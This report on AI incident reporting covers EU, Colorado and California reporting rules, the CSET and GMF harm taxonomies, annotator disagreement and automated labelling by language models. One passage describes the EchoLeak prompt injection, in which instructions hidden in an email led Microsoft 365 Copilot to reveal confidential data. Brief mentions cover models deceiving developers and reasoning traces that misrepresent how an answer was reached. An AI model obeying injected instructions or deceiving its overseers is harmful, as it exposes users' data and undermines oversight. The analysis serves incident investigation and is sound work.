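Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

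Sources disagree on whether the reporting duty was also postponed. The amended *Article 113* postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, but the reporting duty is in Article 73, in a different chapter. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting too, whereas the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, still gives 2 August 2026. The disagreement probably matters little in practice, because the duty covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed.

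The duties for general-purpose models did not change. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office will also receive reports about other systems it supervises, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Colorado has dropped its requirement to report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general. The state replaced its 2024 law before that law took effect, and the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists the requirement among the parts legislators removed. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays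 it.

California took the opposite approach in September 2025 with SB 53. Mengesha and colleagues counted the law among existing reporting duties in May 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The invented citations and the voice-cloning scam would not qualify. New York will apply a similar law from 2027.

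Even a complete report may never reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive, and that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure. Officials could therefore know facts that are unavailable to the AIID. Initial reports may also lack detail. The European Commission's template asks what went wrong and what the likely cause was, but leaves the definitive cause to a final report.

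### Why companies avoid writing harms down

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would collect incidents themselves and share them. Eight years after starting the project, McGregor (2026) conceded in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this had not happened as planned and blamed legal liability. People who sue for damages must show that they were harmed, and an incident record is a written account of harm. Their lawyers may be able to obtain it through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. A company that investigates a failure honestly could therefore create evidence that is later used against it in court.

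The risk was growing when McGregor wrote. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor adds that many companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

This explanation comes from McGregor's conversations with companies and governments, and fits what Richards and colleagues found in the database. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, which at the time meant official statements from the developer or deployer. Only five met that definition, and none explained what the company had learned. Under the 2026 guide, responses also include action by courts, regulators and victims, so a rise in recorded responses will no longer show that companies have become more open.

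Liability also makes some facts public, because lawsuits produce court filings, which Atherton and McGregor rank among the best sources for an incident. Protecting companies from lawsuits might encourage them to keep better internal records, but it could leave editors with fewer court filings.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make products safer but would add little to the public record. McGregor thinks governments should start with AI security incidents, because they already have institutions for sharing software vulnerabilities and the politics are easier. They could add other harms later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wide range of incident terms and is intended to lead to federal reporting. McGregor expects its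 terms and thresholds to be politically difficult.

### What to record when an AI agent fails

The missing facts matter even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers, email and payment accounts. An agent's mistake may start with its training, a misleading web page or a badly designed tool, and the news report may mention only the result. Ezell and colleagues propose what companies should put in an incident report and what they should keep in case an investigator asks for it:

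| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant logs, with sensitive details removed | Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning traces, with timestamps |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training details, safety tests and a log of changes |
| Tools | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What the agent did with each tool, what came back and any errors |

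Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their case study. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a legitimate request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two explanations call for different fixes, and investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning traces to determine which is correct.

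Good records could also give editors better evidence of causation. With the same model version and settings, investigators could rerun an agent without the malicious email and see whether it still leaked the data. They could not rerun a person's decision this way, so they still would not know whether a fraud victim would have paid anyway. A model's written reasoning trace can also be misleading, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

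Full logs may contain private messages and account details, so Ezell and colleagues suggest storing them for an initial period that companies can extend for an investigation, and for longer where agents handle riskier tasks. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

### Harms that never reach the news

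The rules for cautious wording assume that an editor has a report to work from. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that whether an editor has one depends on language, press freedom, access to legal documents, what institutions disclose and how much time the editors have. They expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and cases reported in English. Harms to marginalised groups and harms inside private organisations are more likely to be missing. A country with no records may still have many incidents, and a company may have many records because it has many products or attracts more attention from journalists.

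Editors can reduce the bias by searching local news and regulators' notices in other languages. That works less well when a harm looks like ordinary administration, and Atherton and McGregor also expect the database to miss such harms. The false accusations in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, went on for years before they reached the news.

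## Why do annotators label the same incident differently?

Annotators can add labels to an incident's record so that researchers can find, for example, every incident that injured someone or every incident involving translation software. The AIID calls a set of these labels a *taxonomy* and has never chosen an official one. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the database hosts several because its founder assumed reasonable people could classify the same incident differently.

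Paeth and colleagues see less harm in having several taxonomies than in having several definitions of an incident, because two taxonomies can answer different questions about the same event. One of the two taxonomies they examine records what harm occurred, and the other records why the technology failed. But people also disagree when they apply the same taxonomy to the same reports, which Paeth and colleagues call *inter-annotator variation*.

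### What counts as harm: the CSET taxonomy

The harm taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, define an AI harm by four elements, all of which must be present:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company or a place, experienced
2. a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, or a harm issue, in which it reasonably could have, and
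3. the harm has a direct link to a consequence of the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

This definition is stricter than the AIID's, and some AIID incidents do not meet it. In 2017 a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI's behaviour did not lead to the crash. In another case, doctors used a kidney function formula for decades that underestimated the risk to Black patients. The formula led directly to harm, but CSET does not count statistical or rule-based formulas as AI.

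CSET's stricter definition changes how sectors compare. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give counts for all labelled incidents and for those that meet the definition. Arts and entertainment has more incidents than transport among all labelled incidents (35 to 28), but fewer among those that meet the definition (19 to 21). Education drops from 15 incidents to 6, while law enforcement drops only from 16 to 14.

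CSET also separates *tangible* from *intangible* harm. Other people can observe and verify a tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income. They generally can't observe an intangible harm directly, though they may see its effects. If a child watches a violent video and cries, a bystander sees the tears, but the video could have harmed the child even without them. One incident can involve both, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where families suffered tangible harm from debt and intangible harm from discrimination.

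Annotators choose between three levels of tangible harm, which Hoffmann and Frase illustrate with a self-driving car that runs a red light. It is a harm event if the car injures a pedestrian and a near-miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second. If nobody is near the junction, it is only an issue, although the AIID's 2026 guide would ordinarily accept this case as an incident. Hoffmann and Frase's real example of a near-miss is Incident 8, where they say Uber's car nearly hit another car. Business Insider's account of the video mentioned a pedestrian instead, so people can disagree about the facts of an incident before they choose labels.

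For intangible harm, CSET decided not to separate events from issues, because the distinction is less clear and the AIID's reports often lack the detail needed to make it. Tangible harm must affect someone who is potentially identifiable, but for intangible harm annotators only need to be able to describe the affected group, such as people whose names suggest they are Black.

### Where the annotators disagreed

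Two CSET annotators labelled each incident independently. Other annotators then reviewed the labels, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* sets out the form, which begins with eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects and whether the incident was a controlled test. Many questions allow "maybe". Annotators may record discrimination only if there is clear evidence of it, not because they would expect it from that kind of system.

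Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than tangible harm and were most consistent about deaths. One difficult case involved a Scottish football club that used an AI camera to broadcast its matches. During a game in October 2020, the camera kept mistaking an official's bald head for the ball and missed the play. One annotator might call this a disappointment, while another might say the fans or the official suffered emotional distress.

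Paeth and colleagues learned from such cases that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds. They also learned that it is inherently difficult to know whether an intangible harm occurred or merely could have. A better definition could settle whether distress counts as harm, but an annotator would still have to judge whether the official was distressed.

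CSET avoided some of these arguments by labelling only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these partly because annotators could assess them with reasonable certainty. They left out psychological harm and invasions of privacy, though they acknowledged that both matter. This probably made the labels more consistent, but researchers can't use them to study the kind of distress at issue in the football case.

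Paeth and colleagues do not say how often the annotators agreed or how much the better definitions helped. Someone could calculate this from both annotators' original answers, but not from the final labels, because reviewers had already settled the differences.

The more recent *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) does report how well annotators agreed before discussing their labels. It covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children and tests agreement on a random 150, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for how the system failed, which is unsurprising because news reports rarely give the technical cause.

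### Why the system failed: the GMF taxonomy

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to label those technical causes anyway. Their Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records what a system was for, how its developers built it and what technical fault led to the harm. A goal might be "Face Recognition", a method "Transformer Neural Network", and a failure cause "Distributional Bias". Annotators can add new labels as the technology changes.

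Pittaras and McGregor work through Incident 72, in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. An annotator proceeds from what the reports say to what an expert can infer:

1. The annotator finds the system's purpose in the reports and labels the goal "Translation".
2. The annotator searches the AIID for earlier incidents with the same goal and looks at the methods recorded for them.
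3. Using those incidents and expert knowledge of how developers build translation systems, the annotator chooses the most likely methods.
4. The annotator then searches for earlier incidents with the same methods.
5. From the reports, the goal, the methods, the earlier incidents and the known weaknesses of such systems, the annotator chooses the most likely failure causes.

This procedure lets annotators say something useful when a company has disclosed nothing. But errors can accumulate, because an annotator who picks the wrong method will then look for causes among the wrong incidents. If the first few translation incidents are mislabeled, later annotators may also repeat the mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the label is right.

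The taxonomy therefore records the reasons for each label. Annotators link the label to quotes from the reports and explain their reasoning in a comment. They also add a *confidence modifier*, which is "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they are less sure but still think the label likely. In Incident 72, a report that mentions Facebook's translation feature would make the goal "known". A label for training data as the cause of the failure would normally be "potential" unless Facebook had confirmed it. Other editors can upgrade or downgrade the label if new evidence appears.

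In the first trial, expert annotators labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They marked 51.32% of the labels as potential and the rest as known. On average, each incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, or about 300 labels in all. Pittaras and McGregor say that goals are nearly always known. If so, roughly 60% of the labels for methods and causes were only potential. With almost four per incident, the failure causes are better read as possible explanations than as a diagnosis.

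The modifiers clearly improve on a bare label because researchers can leave out doubtful labels. However, the incidents that remain will tend to be those with the most public technical information. The modifiers also record how sure the annotators were, not whether they agreed, so two people could each mark a different cause as "known" for the same incident.

### Changing systems and harms without a fault

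Paeth and colleagues describe two difficulties that the GMF taxonomy does not solve. One arises when an incident lasts for months or years. The developer may replace the model, change how it works or add safeguards, and each version may have its own methods and faults, though the goal is less likely to change. An annotator can list every method and fault, but readers may be unable to tell which fault belonged to which version.

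The other difficulty is that AI can cause harm without any technical fault. For example, the software used to make the deepfakes that circulated before Turkey's 2023 presidential election may have done exactly what its users wanted. Paeth and colleagues suggest not applying the GMF taxonomy to such incidents. This is reasonable, but anyone who studies only GMF-labelled incidents will then undercount deliberate harms.

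In the 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor distinguish between misuse, failure and security incidents but treat them as overlapping ways to analyse an event. The guide mentions neither the CSET taxonomy nor GMF, so editors still have no rule for which incidents should get GMF labels.

### How many incidents have labels, and what CSET learned from them

Neither taxonomy covers most of the database. In 2024, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. CSET, which stopped annotating in June 2024, reports a total of nearly 300 incidents but does not explain why its count is higher. That total is still less than a fifth of the 1,618 incident numbers the AIID had assigned by August 2026.

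The labelled incidents were still useful. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used more than 200 of them to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm:

| Mechanism | What happens |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system for a harmful purpose |
| Misuse | Users cause harm with a system against its developer's intentions |
| Attack | A cyberattack makes a system behave harmfully |
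| AI failure | A system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased |
| Failure of human oversight | People and the system fail as a team |
| Integration harm | A working system causes harm because of where or how an organisation uses it |

CSET had not chosen its original incidents at random, so Hoffmann tested the categories on a random sample of 200. AI failures, in Hoffmann's sense, contributed to 89 of them. The other 111, more than half the sample, give a rough idea of how many incidents GMF may not suit.

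Integration harm is the mechanism annotators might most easily overlook. In Chicago, ShotSpotter's gunfire alerts led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. An evaluation found that officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. An annotator looking for a technical fault could miss this harm, because it would have occurred even if every alert had been correct.

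In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse. If someone publishes a fake sexual image, for example, outsiders often cannot tell whether the person misused a general image generator or used an app built to make such images. The distinction matters because it may determine whether the remedy involves the developer or the user. Hoffmann reports these cases separately instead of guessing.

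In other doubtful cases, Hoffmann assumed that the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. This assumption partly determines the report's finding that most incidents involve unintentional harm. Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. The incidents show that simple systems can cause serious harm, but comparing the risks requires knowing how often people use each kind of system, which the AIID does not record.

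### Labels from a language model

Human annotators could not keep up with the database, so researchers turned to language models. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which processed every incident in the AIID. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first summarised the reports, listed the harms and classified the incident. It then rated the severity of each harm from structured information alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The tool also stored a short reason for each decision and a confidence rating for each incident.

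The MIT AI Incident Tracker took its ten original categories of harm from the CSET taxonomy and added the severity scale that Hoffmann and Frase had left for later. By December 2026, the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* listed 13 categories, including psychological harm, each with five severity levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so users can't distinguish slight psychological harm from none.

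In early spot checks, Mylius found that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The ratings differed more often for harms that depend on how one reads the reports than for harms that people can count. Human annotators had the same difficulty with intangible harm.

MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research labelled ten incidents independently, then agreed on a final answer for each label. The researchers compared eight models' labels with those answers. For labels with a natural order, they used a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

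The reviewers' agreement score was only 0.31 on the severity of harm, a level usually called "fair", and 0.56 on an incident's risk level under the EU AI Act. Several models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, type of risk and broad cause, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose clearer instructions, after which Opus reached the human level on all five sets of labels.

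These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. With ten incidents, one changed label can move a score by ten percentage points. The researchers also improved the instructions using the same ten incidents they used for the final result, although they plan to test future versions on separate ones.

The comparison also favors the model, because the researchers compared the two people's labels from before they discussed the incidents, but compared the model's labels with the answer the two people later agreed on. That answer is often a compromise, which is usually closer to each person's original rating than the two ratings are to each other. A fairer test would compare the agreed answer with labels from both the model and a third person.

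Mengesha and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a model directly with individual people. The raters also had a narrower task, which was to decide whether an incident matched a specific question.

| Topic | Average kappa between two people | Average kappa between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries involving automated vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| AI chatbots | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. But each average comes from at most six pairs of raters, and one model-human pair on chatbots agreed so perfectly that Mengesha and colleagues suspect the rater had seen the model's labels. They call the comparison a sanity check and do not claim that the model is equivalent to a person.

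### Does automation remove disagreement or hide it?

Using a single model removes one source of variation, because it applies the same instructions to every incident. In the MIT test, Opus 4.6 gave the same label 94% of the time when the researchers repeated a task, compared with 69% for the least consistent model. Consistent labels make trends easier to follow, but a model can repeat the same questionable judgement every time. If two experts disagree about how serious a harm was, a model that always assigns a "3" does not resolve their disagreement, and people who see only the "3" will not know about it.

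Automation therefore mostly hides disagreement unless researchers preserve it. Automation could also make cultural bias harder to notice. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against applying one country's assumptions about privacy, dignity or harm everywhere. When annotators come from different backgrounds, their disagreements can reveal such an assumption, but a single model may apply it to the whole database with no disagreement to reveal it.

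Other researchers already use the tracker's ratings as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 44,940 severity ratings from 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings, for direct, indirect and inferred harm in ten categories. The file also contains confidence ratings and notes on missing information, but the analysis uses the severity ratings. The large number of ratings can make the results look precise, even though two people who rated ten of the incidents agreed only modestly on severity.

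Researchers can record disagreement by having several models label each incident. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a test of a widely used list of security risks, used three models from different companies to label 6,639 incidents independently. Each model chose one of 20 categories or marked the incident as out of scope. The analysis keeps the level of agreement as a sign of confidence, so readers can be more cautious about incidents on which the models disagreed. Three models can still make the same mistake, and according to the analysis, its labels are less reliable for news stories about discrimination and deepfakes than for security incidents. Such stories make up much of the AIID.

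MIT's researchers also propose a future version in which their models score how relevant each of seven types of risk is to an incident, instead of choosing one as they do now. A deepfake scam, for example, could score highly for both misinformation and malicious use. This would show when a choice between categories was close, but the tracker would still need labels from more than two people to show how much human judgements vary.
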